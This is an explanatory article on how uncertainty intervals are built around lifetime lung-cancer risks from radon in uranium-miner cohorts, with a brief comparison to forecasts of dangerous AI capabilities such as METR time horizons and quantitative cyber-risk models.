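# Uncertainty intervals in lifetime radiation risk and in forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities

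## What are lifetime radiation risks and dangerous-capability forecasts?

A lifetime radiation risk is an estimate of how much an exposure to radiation adds to a person's chance of eventually dying from a disease, usually cancer. Radiation protection bodies use these estimates when they advise governments on exposure limits for workplaces and homes. A dangerous-capability forecast is an estimate of how good AI systems are or will become at things that could do great harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Some forecasts also estimate the harm itself. Analysts in both fields calculate their estimates from several uncertain numbers, so they need to give a range around the best estimate.

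Radon is a well-documented example of a lifetime radiation risk. This radioactive gas forms as uranium decays in rock and soil, and it collects in mines and badly ventilated buildings. Its decay products settle in the airways and irradiate the lungs, which makes radon one of the leading causes of lung cancer after smoking. Most of what epidemiologists know about the size of the risk comes from studies of uranium miners, who breathed far more radon than other people do.

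Researchers study the miners through cohort studies, in which they choose a group of people, record each person's exposure, and follow the group for decades to see who dies, when, and of what. The largest single cohort of uranium miners comes from Wismut, a company that mined uranium in East Germany. According to *Lifetime risks for lung cancer related to radon exposure* (Sommer, 2025), the cohort includes almost 59,000 men who worked there between 1946 and 1989, and 4,329 of them had died of lung cancer by the end of 2018. *Lifetime excess absolute risk for lung cancer due to exposure to radon* (Kreuzer, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) used pooled data from seven cohorts in five countries, with 119,709 miners and 7,754 lung cancer deaths.

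Researchers measure a miner's exposure in working level months (WLM). One WLM is the exposure from a month's work (170 hours) in air that carries a fixed amount of energy in radon decay products. An office with 300 becquerels of radon per cubic metre, the level at which German rules require action, gives a worker about 0.38 WLM a year. Early miners had much higher exposures. *Lifetime Risks for Lung Cancer due to Occupational Radon Exposure* (Sommer, Heinzl and colleagues, 2025) puts the average career total at 1,750 WLM for Wismut miners who started before 1955, and at 54 WLM for those who started after 1970.

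### From a cohort to a lifetime risk

Three quantities go into the calculation, and each varies with age. The baseline rate, r₀(t), is how often people of age t die of lung cancer in a year without the exposure. The excess relative risk, ERR(t), is the proportion by which the exposure raises that rate: if 200 in every 100,000 people aged 70 would die of lung cancer in a year anyway, an ERR of 0.5 makes it 300. The survival function, S(t), is the chance of still being alive at age t. The lifetime excess absolute risk (LEAR) is the added probability of dying from the disease over a whole life, and analysts compute it by multiplying the three at every age and adding up the products:

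LEAR ≈ Σ r₀(t) × ERR(t) × S(t), for t from 0 to 94

If 75% of people live to age 70, the term for the 70-year-olds in the earlier example is 0.002 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.00075, or 75 extra deaths per 100,000 people born. These are invented round numbers. The sum has 95 such terms.

The number of deaths that radon adds at each age depends on the baseline rate. Lung cancer is so rare at 30 that doubling the rate adds almost no deaths, whereas doubling it at 70 adds a great many. The result also depends on the population, because a country of heavy smokers has a higher baseline rate for the exposure to multiply. The ERR describes how much radon raises that rate. It increases linearly with cumulative exposure, but the slope is lower at older ages and for miners exposed at a high rate, and in most studies it also falls with time since exposure. The survival function accounts for people who die of something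 else first. In the pooled cohort, Kreuzer and colleagues found that ages 70 to 75 contribute most to the total. Contributions drop steeply after that because all three factors are falling.

The LEAR depends on how much radon a person breathes and when, so analysts fix an exposure scenario, usually 2 WLM a year from age 18 to 64, or 94 WLM in all. Dividing the LEAR by that total gives a LEAR per WLM, which for the full pooled cohort was 5.38 in 10,000, or about 5% for the full 94 WLM. Kreuzer and colleagues explain that at 5 in 10,000 per WLM, 100 people exposed to 100 WLM each would suffer five extra lung cancer deaths.

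The LEAR uses the same survival function for exposed and unexposed people, so it ignores the fact that radon deaths leave fewer exposed people alive. This hardly matters at low and moderate exposures, where two common alternatives that account for those deaths give nearly the same answer. It matters much more at 1,750 WLM, where one of the LEARs that Sommer, Heinzl and colleagues calculated was 151%, even though a probability cannot exceed 100%.

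Researchers cannot observe a LEAR in a cohort study because, as Sommer points out, they cannot assign each lung cancer death with certainty to a particular radon exposure. Instead, they calculate it from baseline rates and a survival function taken from national death statistics, an ERR estimated from data on miners, and a scenario the analyst picks. Any interval around the LEAR also depends on this combination of sources and choices.

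### What an interval can mean

Suppose an evaluator gives an AI system 20 tasks and it completes 12 of them. The sample success rate is 60%, but the evaluator wants to know the rate over all tasks of that kind.

A 95% confidence interval treats the true rate as fixed and the sample as random. The standard formula gives roughly 39% to 81%. If the evaluator repeatedly drew a new set of 20 tasks and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Statisticians call that share the coverage. It describes the method used to compute the interval, rather than any single interval.

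To compute a credible interval, the evaluator starts with a prior, which describes how likely each possible rate seemed before the test, and updates it with the results. If every rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, the interval runs from about 38% to 78%, and the evaluator can say that the true rate lies inside it with 95% probability. Most people want to be able to say this about an interval, but it requires choosing a prior. With a flat prior like this one, the two intervals are often close, as Sommer, Fenske and colleagues (2024) found when they tried both methods on the German miners in *Methods to derive uncertainty intervals for lifetime risks for lung cancer*.

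Now suppose the evaluator wants to know the success rate on real work, which is messier than the test. No data exist on the difference, so the evaluator asks some specialists, who judge that the rate would be 10 to 30 percentage points lower. Treating that as a 95% range and combining it with the confidence interval gives about 16% to 64%. The new interval is only a little wider than the old one, but its center is 20 points lower, and that shift comes entirely from the specialists' judgment. If they are wrong, adding more test tasks won't correct the error.

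Radiation research also uses intervals of this mixed sort. Analysts calculate a LEAR using a reference table of lung cancer rates that gives no margins of error. Sommer, Fenske and colleagues used the variation in rates between countries as the uncertainty. They call the resulting intervals subjective confidence intervals and warn against reading any interval around a LEAR as a classical confidence interval, so "uncertainty interval" is the safer general term.

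### Where the uncertainty comes from

In 1992 Thomas and colleagues divided the uncertainty in lifetime risks into three kinds, and Sommer still uses the division.

Sampling uncertainty arises because a cohort contains a limited number of people and deaths. Another 59,000 miners with the same exposures would have died at somewhat different ages, which would have changed the fitted numbers in the ERR equation. Statistical theory describes this variation well, and the variation shrinks as the cohort grows.

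Model uncertainty is uncertainty about the form of the risk equation. An analyst might let the ERR depend only on cumulative exposure, or also on age, time since exposure and exposure rate. The ERR can change with these factors smoothly or in steps. Data on more miners will not necessarily show which form is right. Sommer, Heinzl and colleagues calculated LEARs per WLM for 84 combinations of risk model, reference population and exposure scenario. The results ran from 0.58 to 8.80 in 10,000, a fifteenfold range, and the choice of risk model was a major cause. Not all of this range reflects uncertainty about the equation's form, because the seven risk models also came from different groups of miners. Sommer notes that differences between risk models often come more from the cohort data than from the structure of the equation.

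The remaining errors are those that no probability distribution describes. For example, nobody measured radon in the Wismut mines before 1955, and experts later reconstructed the earlier concentrations from measurements made from that year on. Some researchers have tried to model how wrong these estimates might be, but there are no records to check the reconstruction against. Mistaken assumptions also belong here, such as the assumption that a risk found in miners carries over to everyone else, a step epidemiologists call transport.

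Sommer, Fenske and colleagues derived intervals that account for sampling uncertainty. They argue that for radon this is enough for practical purposes, because the other sources of uncertainty are either small or impossible to quantify. Readers who think the unquantified sources could be large may not accept this.

### Three forecasts under one name

AI developers base their safety policies on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer requires stronger safeguards or some other action. A forecast about a threshold may estimate how capable a system is now, when systems will cross the threshold, or how much harm will follow. A forecaster can have a narrow interval for one of these quantities and know almost nothing about another.

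Even an AI system's present capability has to be estimated. A common measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a 50% time horizon of two hours to mean that METR would expect the system to succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the system itself works, and the tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR estimates the horizon from a curve that relates the system's successes to the time people need for each task. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to do them and averages their times, but for some it has to rely on experts' guesses.

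The estimated time horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it. In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and new testing software, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had already scored. The estimates shifted even though the models had not changed, but most stayed within their earlier intervals. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set, and in November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. By then METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored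 the designs, so the results also depend on human judgement, and they found none of the designs useful.

Calculating a crossing date requires the present level, a growth rate, and a threshold in the same units. Suppose a system's horizon is 16 hours and the danger begins at 160 hours, a little over three doublings away. If the horizon doubles every four months, the pace that Newsroom America reports for METR's original plot, it will reach the threshold in about 13 months. If it doubles every six months, it will take about 20. A threshold of 320 hours would add one more doubling to either estimate. The threshold is often the weakest of these inputs, because someone has to decide which horizon, if any, corresponds to the danger.

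Even whether a model has already crossed a capability threshold may have to be estimated. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with the AI developer Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it "plausible" that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. They had far more access than outsiders normally get, but this did not settle such questions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that this was partly because much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so other researchers cannot redo the estimate.

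Estimating harm takes more than forecasting a capability. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object that capability thresholds measure only the source of a risk and leave out who would use the capability, against whom, and how successfully. For cyberattacks, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They first estimate these factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then estimate how much AI would raise them. The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), considers separately how AI might make attacks more likely to succeed, increase their number, and let attackers go after richer and better defended victims. The LEAR also combines a baseline with a proportional increase.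 But the miners' ERR is estimated from thousands of recorded deaths, while Murray and colleagues have so little data on harm from AI that they ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each factor.

Monte Carlo propagation can turn either sort of input into an interval. A computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, recalculates the result, and repeats this many times. Sommer and colleagues did this 100,000 times for the LEAR and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results to get a 95% interval. Murray and colleagues run the same kind of simulation on their experts' ranges. The procedure works the same way on guesses as on death counts, and the resulting intervals look alike. What must be true of the inputs for a 95% interval around the result to deserve 95% confidence?

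## How is an uncertainty interval put around a lifetime risk?

In a preprint posted in December 2024, Sommer and colleagues calculated intervals for the Wismut miners that show how much sampling uncertainty could change a LEAR. According to Sommer, nobody had calculated such intervals before for lung cancer from radon at work. The preprint does not seem to have been published in a journal.

### Fitting the risk equation

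The analysts first sort the miners' histories into a large table. Each cell covers a range of ages, calendar years, exposures and lengths of employment. It records the total years that miners in those ranges spent under observation (the person-years) and how many of them died of lung cancer. A miner moves from cell to cell as he ages and accumulates exposure.

Poisson regression treats the number of deaths in each cell as a random count around an expected value:

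expected deaths = person-years × baseline rate × (1 + ERR)

Suppose a cell holds 20,000 person-years and the baseline rate is 1 death per 1,000 person-years. The analysts would expect 20 deaths without radon and 30 with an ERR of 0.5. Under a Poisson distribution, the standard deviation of a count is the square root of its expected value. For an expected count of 30 that is about 5.5, so counts between about 25 and 35 would be unremarkable. For an expected count of 3 the standard deviation is 1.7, which is more than half the expected count, compared with less than a fifth for the larger cell.

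The baseline rate in this equation comes from the miners themselves, with a separate rate for each combination of age, calendar year and length of employment. The regression estimates the ERR by comparing more exposed with less exposed miners within each combination. Most Wismut miners smoked, so comparing them with the general public would have mixed up the effects of tobacco and radon. The analysts use death rates from a wider population only later, when they calculate the LEAR.

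The ERR needs an equation of its own. For men who joined Wismut in 1960 or later, the equation that fits best is

ERR(t) = β × W(t) × exp[α × (A − 30) + ε × (T − 20)]

Here W(t) is the miner's cumulative exposure in WLM at age t, excluding the last five years because lung cancer takes time to develop. A is the age by which he had received half of that exposure, and T is the number of years since then. β, α and ε have to be estimated from the data.

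A computer searches for the values that make the observed deaths most probable, called the maximum-likelihood estimates. The estimate of β is about 0.047, so each WLM adds 4.7% to the baseline rate for a man who received half his exposure by age 30 and is now 50. The estimate of ε is about −0.076, so the added risk shrinks by about 7% with each further year since exposure. The estimate of α is −0.03, so the added risk also shrinks by about 3% for each year older the man was when exposed.

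The same calculation shows how precisely the deaths determine these values. The more a small change in β lowers the probability of the observed deaths, the narrower the confidence interval for β. Its 95% interval is wide, from 0.016 to 0.079, and the one for α includes zero, so the data do not show whether age at exposure matters at all. A steep slope that fades quickly may also fit the deaths about as well as a gentle slope that fades slowly, so errors in the parameter estimates can be related. A covariance matrix records the variance of each estimate and how errors in different estimates vary together.

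### From fitted numbers to a lifetime risk

If a cohort is large enough, maximum-likelihood estimates follow a multivariate normal distribution (a bell curve in several dimensions) centered on the true values. Nobody knows the true values, so Sommer and colleagues center the distribution on their estimates and take its spread from the covariance matrix. They call this the approximate normality assumption.

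Each of their 100,000 draws from this distribution is a set of parameters that gives an ERR at every age. They use each draw's ERRs to calculate a LEAR, with the standard exposure scenario and fixed death rates. The interval is the middle 95% of these LEARs. The death rates are those the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) publishes for a mixed European, American and Asian population.

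With so many draws, random noise in the simulation moves the ends of a typical interval by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. A million draws would reduce that noise but would not make the interval noticeably narrower, because its width comes from the limited number of deaths. Anyone with the published estimates and covariance matrix can easily repeat the method without access to the miners' records.

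For the simplest risk equation one can skip the simulation and do the calculation by hand. Suppose the ERR is just proportional to exposure, so that ERR(t) = β × W(t). Because β is the same at every age, it comes out of the sum:

LEAR = β × C, where C = Σ r₀(t) × W(t) × S(t)

With the ICRP's rates and the standard scenario, C is 4.27. This is roughly the full exposure of 94 WLM multiplied by the share of the reference population who die of lung cancer anyway, which is a little under 5%. C is slightly less than that product because, although most of these deaths come after the full 94 WLM has accumulated, some come earlier.

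The estimated ERR for men who joined from 1960 is 1.34 per 100 WLM, or 0.0134 per WLM, with a standard error of 0.0030. The rest is multiplication:

- The LEAR is 0.0134 × 4.27 = 0.057, or 5.7%.
- Its standard error is 0.0030 × 4.27 = 0.0128, or 1.28 percentage points.
- The 95% interval is 5.7% plus or minus 1.96 × 1.28, or about 3.2% to 8.2%.

The main results give the same interval. Another table in the paper gives 3.0% to 8.4%, which does not match the standard error stated beneath it.

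In this model the LEAR has the same relative uncertainty as β, because C is treated as known. Changing the population changes C, which scales the LEAR and its interval by the same factor. C is 5.49 with male death rates, which gives a LEAR of 7.4%, and 2.67 with female rates, which gives 3.6%.

### Results for five risk models

Sommer and colleagues applied the method to five risk models. Two use data from all the Wismut miners, and three use data only from those who joined in 1960 or later. In "parametric" models, the ERR changes smoothly with age and time, as in the equation above. The BEIR VI models, whose form comes from a 1999 report by the US National Research Council, divide age, time since exposure and exposure rate into bands and estimate a separate factor for each band. Each number in brackets is a relative width, the length of the interval divided by the estimate.

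| Risk model | LEAR (%) | Interval from risk model parameters | Interval from lung cancer baseline rates | Interval from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric, all miners | 3.43 | 2.06 to 4.81 (0.80) | 2.57 to 4.17 (0.47) | 1.88 to 4.99 (0.91) |
| BEIR VI, all miners | 2.95 | 1.27 to 4.31 (1.03) | 2.18 to 3.47 (0.44) | 1.15 to 4.28 (1.06) |
| Simple linear, joined from 1960 | 5.71 | 3.19 to 8.22 (0.88) | 4.02 to 6.66 (0.46) | 2.77 to 8.14 (0.94) |
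| Parametric, joined from 1960 | 6.70 | 3.26 to 12.28 (1.34) | 4.96 to 8.11 (0.47) | 3.00 to 11.98 (1.34) |
| BEIR VI, joined from 1960 | 5.74 | −10.55 to 25.42 (6.27) | 4.29 to 7.36 (0.53) | −9.91 to 23.17 (5.76) |

The estimates differ noticeably between the two groups of miners. The last three models are fitted to the same men and the same deaths, and their central estimates are all around 6%, but their intervals from risk model parameters have relative widths of 0.88, 1.34 and 6.27. The linear model has one ERR parameter, the parametric model has three, and the BEIR VI model has more.

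The linear model fits the miners' deaths worse than the parametric model does, because it ignores the way risk fades with time. Its interval is narrow because it assumes there is no fading to estimate, so the narrowness is not a good reason to prefer it. All these intervals measure how uncertain the LEAR would be if the chosen equation were right, and a wrong equation with few parameters can produce a very narrow interval.

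The interval for the parametric model is also lopsided, extending 3.4 percentage points below the estimate and 5.6 above it. Because α and ε are inside an exponential, a normal distribution of α becomes a skewed distribution of risks, with a long tail on the high side.

### Why one of the intervals is impossible

The lower end of the last model's interval, −10.55%, would mean that radon prevents lung cancer deaths in more than 10% of people. Fewer than 5% of the reference population would die of lung cancer without radon, so radon cannot prevent that many deaths. This impossible value comes from using the method on a model with too many parameters for its data.

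According to the 2023 cohort update in Sommer's dissertation, 26,764 men joined in 1960 or later. This group is young, and only about a quarter had died by the end of 2018, 663 of them from lung cancer. The BEIR VI model divides those 663 deaths among its bands. Even for men under 55 with recent exposure at low rates, the ERR per 100 WLM was 6.92, with an interval from below zero to 16.59. In the full cohort, with 4,329 lung cancer deaths, the corresponding figure was 2.50, with an interval from 0.81 to 4.18.

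The older age bands widen the interval more. The LEAR depends mostly on ages around 70 and later, which few of these miners had reached. The model therefore estimates its factors for old age from very few deaths, and the LEAR formula then multiplies them by the highest baseline rates. The parametric model assumes a smooth curve, so deaths at 55 help determine the risk at 75. This assumption makes its interval much narrower, but the interval does not account for the possibility that the curve has a different shape.

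The normal approximation makes things worse. It is accurate for very large cohorts, but with few deaths per parameter the true distribution of the estimates may be skewed. The normal distribution is symmetrical and has no lower limit, so it can produce a negative factor for old age. Sommer and colleagues recommend caution with this model and expect it to improve as the miners age and more of them die.

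A normal approximation could also produce a plausible interval that is somewhat too narrow or in slightly the wrong place, which is harder to notice than an impossible interval. Analysts can check for this by simulating many cohorts with a known risk and measuring the intervals' coverage, which is how often they contain that risk. The 2024 paper does not include such a test, so the coverage of its intervals is unknown even if the risk equations are right.

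### Adding evidence from other miners

Sommer and colleagues also computed Bayesian credible intervals. They drew the parameters from the posterior distribution, which is the prior updated with the miners' deaths, and calculated a LEAR from each draw as before. This method does not rely on the normal approximation, and a prior can rule out impossible values such as a negative slope. But it requires the cohort data and much more computing, so they could apply it only to the linear and parametric models for men who joined in 1960 or later. It was too slow for the BEIR VI model, where it would have been most useful.

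They used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm to draw from the posterior for the parametric model. The algorithm takes a random walk through possible values of β, α and ε. At each step it compares a proposed set of values with the current one, and accepts or rejects the proposal so that, over time, the walk visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. They ran 110,000 steps and discarded the first 10,000, which may still depend on the starting point. The uncertainty interval is the narrowest range containing 95% of the resulting LEARs.

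With a flat prior, the LEAR was 6.74% and the interval was 2.96% to 11.09%, compared with 3.26% to 12.28% from the normal approximation. Part of the difference is because the flat-prior interval is the narrowest range containing 95% of the distribution, while the other leaves out 2.5% at each end. The narrowest range lies lower when the distribution has a long upper tail.

They then replaced the flat prior with one based on a joint study of Czech and French uranium miners, whose parameters alone would give a LEAR of 4.30%. They centered each parameter's prior on the Czech and French estimate and varied the prior's width. For the slope β they used a gamma distribution, which allows only positive values, and for α and ε they used normal distributions.

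| Relative standard deviation of the prior for β | Standard deviation of the priors for α and ε | LEAR (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prior | Flat prior | 6.74 | 2.96 to 11.09 |
| 71% | 0.02 | 5.56 | 2.76 to 8.98 |
| 32% | 0.02 | 5.27 | 2.89 to 8.15 |
| 14% | 0.02 | 4.99 | 3.14 to 7.26 |
| 14% | 0.005 | 4.43 | 3.34 to 5.66 |
| 14% | 0.1 | 6.35 | 2.95 to 9.91 |

As the prior gets stronger, the estimate moves from the German result toward the Czech and French one, and the interval narrows. In the fourth row the LEAR is 4.99%, down from 6.74%, and the interval is about half its original length.

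In the last row, the prior is strong for the slope but weak for α and ε, and both the LEAR and the interval stay close to where they started. So most of the change comes from evidence from the Czech and French miners about how risk depends on age at exposure and fades over time. The German data determine these effects poorly, and a lifetime risk depends heavily on them because calculating it requires projecting the ERR into old age.

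In the linear model, the slope for the same Czech and French miners is 0.016 per WLM, which gives a LEAR of 6.83%. A strong prior based on this slope raises the German LEAR from 5.7% to 6.5%, rather than lowering it. The same miners give a LEAR of 4.30% under another equation, so an analyst who uses their data as a prior must still choose an equation.

Sommer and colleagues set the strength of the prior to a series of values to see the effect, and these values did not come from the Czech and French data either. They describe this as a test of the method, not an attempt to represent real prior knowledge. Anyone who wanted to rely on the narrower intervals would have to justify a particular strength, and it would be circular to choose a strong prior because it gives a narrow interval. They could start from the number of deaths in the other cohort, but they would also have to judge how similar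 the two groups of miners were.

### How uncertain are the baseline rates?

So far the baseline rates have been fixed. Sommer and colleagues measured how much they vary between countries using lung cancer death rates from the World Health Organization (WHO). The data covered men and women in European, American and Asian countries in five years between 2001 and 2021. For people aged 70 to 74 this gave 386 observations, each weighted equally regardless of the country's size.

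They fitted a gamma distribution to each age group, which suits rates because it cannot go below zero. The distributions are very wide. At ages 70 to 74, the average is 205 deaths per 100,000 people a year, but the middle 95% of the distribution runs from about 20 to about 600. In the simulation, they held the risk model fixed, drew a lung cancer rate for every age, and computed the LEAR, again repeating this 100,000 times.

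The resulting intervals have relative widths of 0.44 to 0.53, which is surprisingly narrow for such uncertain inputs. For the linear model, the interval is 4.02% to 6.66%. A log-normal distribution fits the WHO data about as well as a gamma distribution but has a heavier upper tail, and using it raises the relative width for the linear model from 0.46 to 0.68. Uncertainty in death rates from all causes, which affect the LEAR through survival, contributes only about 0.1.

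Sommer and colleagues found that varying the baseline lung cancer rates along with the risk model parameters barely widened the intervals. For the linear model, the relative width rose from 0.88 with the parameters alone to 0.94 with both. They conclude that analysts can usually leave out the uncertainty in the baseline rates.

They explain this by pointing out that the LEAR multiplies the ERR by the baseline rate. Citing a 1960 paper by Goodman on the variance of products, they note that a product of independent random variables need not have a larger variance than its factors. This is true, but it doesn't explain the result. Multiplying an uncertain number by something close to 0.01 does reduce its variance, but only because the answer is a smaller number. What matters here is the uncertainty relative to the estimate. If two independent factors have relative standard deviations a and b,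 the relative standard deviation c of their product satisfies

c² = a² + b² + a²b²

So in relative terms a product is always more uncertain than either factor. When a and b are fairly small, the last term hardly matters and c is close to √(a² + b²). Statisticians call this adding errors in quadrature. The errors combine like the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle in Pythagoras' theorem, so a much smaller error adds little to the total. An error half as large as the main one increases the total by 12%, and one a quarter as large by 3%.

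The same rule applies approximately to the relative widths of intervals. For the linear model it gives √(0.88² + 0.46²) = 0.99, an increase of about 13%. The reported increase is smaller. For the other two models of men who joined in 1960 or later, the combined interval is no wider, or even narrower, which cannot happen if the errors are independent and the center of the interval does not change.

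But the interval's center also moves, because the WHO rates are lower than the ICRP's at the ages that matter most, by 15% at ages 70 to 74. In the linear model, this lowers the average simulated LEAR by about 8%. The whole interval shrinks with it, but Sommer and colleagues still divide its length by the original estimate of 5.7%. With this shift included, the quadrature rule gives 0.93, close to the reported 0.94. The baseline rates therefore have a small effect because their error is added in quadrature to a larger one and because the reference population changes.

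Quadrature also matters for a rough check elsewhere in the paper that needs no risk equation. Sommer and colleagues compared the share of miners in different exposure groups who would die of lung cancer by age 85. The share was 2.69 percentage points higher for men with 50 to 100 WLM than for men with no exposure. They paired the lowest plausible value for one group with the highest for the other, which gave an interval of −0.78 to 6.17 for the difference. Because the interval included zero, they did not count the difference as statistically significant.

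This method adds the two margins of error, 1.28 and 2.19, as if one group's estimate were always too high when the other's was too low. The groups contain different men, so the errors are independent and should be added in quadrature, which gives a margin of 2.54 rather than 3.47. The interval becomes 0.15 to 5.23, which excludes zero. A standard test comparing the two groups over all ages also found a significant difference.

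### Errors that are shared across ages

The quadrature rule only works for independent errors. If two errors tend to go in the same direction, the combined error is larger than the rule gives, and if they are perfectly correlated, it is their sum. Sommer and colleagues had good reason to treat the risk model and the baseline rates as independent, since the model comes from data on miners and the rates come from national statistics. But they also drew the baseline rate at each age independently of the rates at other ages, which is much harder to defend.

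The gamma distributions describe differences between populations, and those differences persist from one age to the next. A country where many people have smoked for decades will have high lung cancer rates at 70, 71 and 72. The simulation may draw a rate of three times the average at age 70 and a tenth of the average at 71, a pattern not found in any real country. Over dozens of ages the high and low draws largely cancel out, which is how such wide distributions can produce such a narrow interval.

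One can estimate the size of the effect from the gamma distributions in the paper's supplement. For the linear model, a separate draw for each year of age gives a relative width of 0.46, the same as the published figure. The death rates come in five-year age groups, and one draw per group would raise the width to about 1.0, which is more than the width from the risk model parameters. If a single draw moved the rates at all ages up or down together, the width would be about 2.6, and the LEAR would range from roughly 0.5% to 15%.

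That last figure is an upper limit, because populations also differ in how lung cancer rates change with age, so the errors are not completely shared across ages. Sommer and colleagues (2025) found that rates fell after age 85 in countries with many smokers but stayed about level in those with few. The right width lies between 0.46 and 2.6, and finding it would require estimating the correlations between ages from the WHO data.

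A comparison of men and women suggests that the published interval is too narrow. The WHO data include both sexes, and men have higher lung cancer rates at every age. The linear model gives a LEAR of 7.4% with the ICRP's male rates and 3.6% with its female rates. Both values fall outside the interval for uncertain baseline rates, which runs from 4.02% to 6.66%. Differences in smoking between countries also affect many ages at once, so the interval may be too narrow even if it is meant for a population averaged over both sexes.

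Sommer includes correlation across ages in a long list of possible sources of uncertainty, but notes that many of them are hard to quantify or have little influence. Correlation across ages could be quantified, and it could have a lot of influence.

Sommer and colleagues also tested uncertain exposure by letting a worker's exposure vary randomly around an average of 2 WLM a year. In the most uncertain case, exposure in a single year could easily range from 0.2 to 8.6 WLM. Yet the LEAR from the linear model stayed between 3.97% and 8.43%, because they drew each of the 47 working years separately, so years of low exposure offset years of high exposure. A worker in a badly ventilated mine may have high exposure every year, with no low years to offset it.

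### Which inputs matter most?

In the 2025 study, Sommer and colleagues replaced one input at a time with a realistic alternative, rather than assigning probability distributions to the inputs, and calculated how much the LEAR per WLM changed. For baseline rates, they used the ICRP's population and two others that they constructed. One combined Greece, the Netherlands and Norway, where about a third of people aged 15 or over smoked daily in 2000. The other combined Costa Rica, the United States and Sweden, where between 12% and 19% did.

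The choice of risk model strongly affected the estimated lifetime risk, and so did lung cancer rates with all seven models. The exposure scenario had little effect on the LEAR per WLM in six of the seven.

This seems to conflict with the 2024 paper's advice that analysts can leave out the uncertainty in baseline rates, but the two studies varied the rates differently. The 2025 study switched between whole populations, such as heavy smokers and light smokers, which changes the rates at many ages together, so the changes accumulate. The 2024 paper drew the rate at each age separately, so the changes can cancel. The 2025 study shows more realistically how populations differ, but it assigns no probabilities to its alternatives, so it cannot produce a 95% interval.

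The purpose of an interval determines whether it should include these differences. International bodies often fix a reference population so that they can compare results from different groups of miners. The baseline rates are then part of the definition of the LEAR, and an interval based only on the risk model parameters is appropriate. The advice in the 2024 paper is sound for this use.

To estimate the risk in a country with good death records, it makes more sense to use that country's own baseline rates, which are known very precisely, than to put an interval around another population's. In the supplement to the 2024 paper, Sommer and colleagues recalculated the LEAR from the linear model using German lung cancer rates for 2016 and keeping the ICRP's survival function. They got 4.66%, compared with 5.72% using the ICRP's lung cancer rates, which date from the 1990s. The difference is about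 50 times the sampling uncertainty in the German rates, which was only about 0.02 percentage points either way because Germany records so many lung cancer deaths.

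## What do radiation risk intervals leave out?

Wismut's own data are enough to test its intervals. With the best-fitting equation for the full cohort, Sommer and colleagues got a LEAR of 3.43%, with an interval from 2.06% to 4.81%. With the best-fitting equation for the men who joined from 1960, they got 6.70%, well above that interval. The other two equations for these men give about 5.7%, also above it.

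Chance could explain part of the gap. The interval for the later men starts at 3.26%, so the two intervals overlap. If treated as independent, the estimates are about 1.7 standard errors apart on a log scale, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. But the later men also belong to the full cohort, and estimates that share data should differ less than independent ones.

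Kreuzer and colleagues list other possible reasons why the full cohort gives such low estimates. The early exposure records may be wrong, silicosis may have killed men who would otherwise have developed lung cancer, and researchers may have missed some deaths before 1960. The interval reflects only sampling uncertainty, so it doesn't account for any of these problems.

The full cohort has many more deaths than the later group, so its interval is narrower relative to its estimate. An analyst who chose by relative width would pick the full cohort, but Sommer and colleagues prefer the later group for estimating risks at low exposures because its exposure data are better.

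### Errors in the exposure records

Random mistakes in exposure records usually make radon look less dangerous than it is. Suppose half of a group of miners were exposed to 50 WLM and half to 150, and each WLM adds 1% to the baseline rate of lung cancer. The two halves have 1.5 and 2.5 times the baseline rate. Suppose also that the records give a fifth of the miners in each half the other half's exposure. The miners recorded at 50 WLM would have 1.7 times the baseline rate, and those recorded at 150 would have 2.3 times. The apparent effect of each WLM would drop from 1% to 0.6%. With a million miners, the confidence interval would be very narrow and centered on 0.6%.

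Mistakes that affect everyone can bias the estimate in either direction. If an expert overestimates the radon in a mine, every man who worked there is assigned too high an exposure, and the estimated risk per WLM is too low. When researchers reassessed exposures for some of the miners at Beaverlodge in Canada, the new values were about 60% higher than the old ones. Raising every man's exposure by 60% would cut the estimated risk per WLM by 38%. A reassessment that also changes which men had the most exposure could offset that reduction.

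The Beaverlodge figures come from the National Research Council's *Health Effects of Exposure to Radon* (1999), the BEIR VI report, which pooled 11 cohorts of miners. The committee that wrote it kept the old Beaverlodge exposure estimates because the new ones covered only a sample of the men. BEIR VI also reports that when researchers improved the records of the Czech miners, the estimated excess relative risk rose from 0.37% to 0.61% per WLM, mostly because of the better exposure data. The improved records still contained errors.

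Exposures other than radon can change the risk estimate. The Chinese tin miners in the same report also breathed arsenic, and adjusting for it cut their excess relative risk from 0.61% to 0.16% per WLM. The adjustment made little difference in the other cohorts, but only one of those had measurements of arsenic.

The National Research Council committee thought it difficult or impossible to say how much exposure error had affected its results. As one check, it fitted a model only to miners with less than 50 WLM, who mostly worked in later years, when exposure records were better. This model's estimate was 17,500 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States from radon in homes, compared with 15,400 and 21,800 from the committee's two preferred models. This is somewhat reassuring, but the interval for the low-exposure estimate ran from 3,300 to 32,600, so even a large bias in the main models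 might not have shown up.

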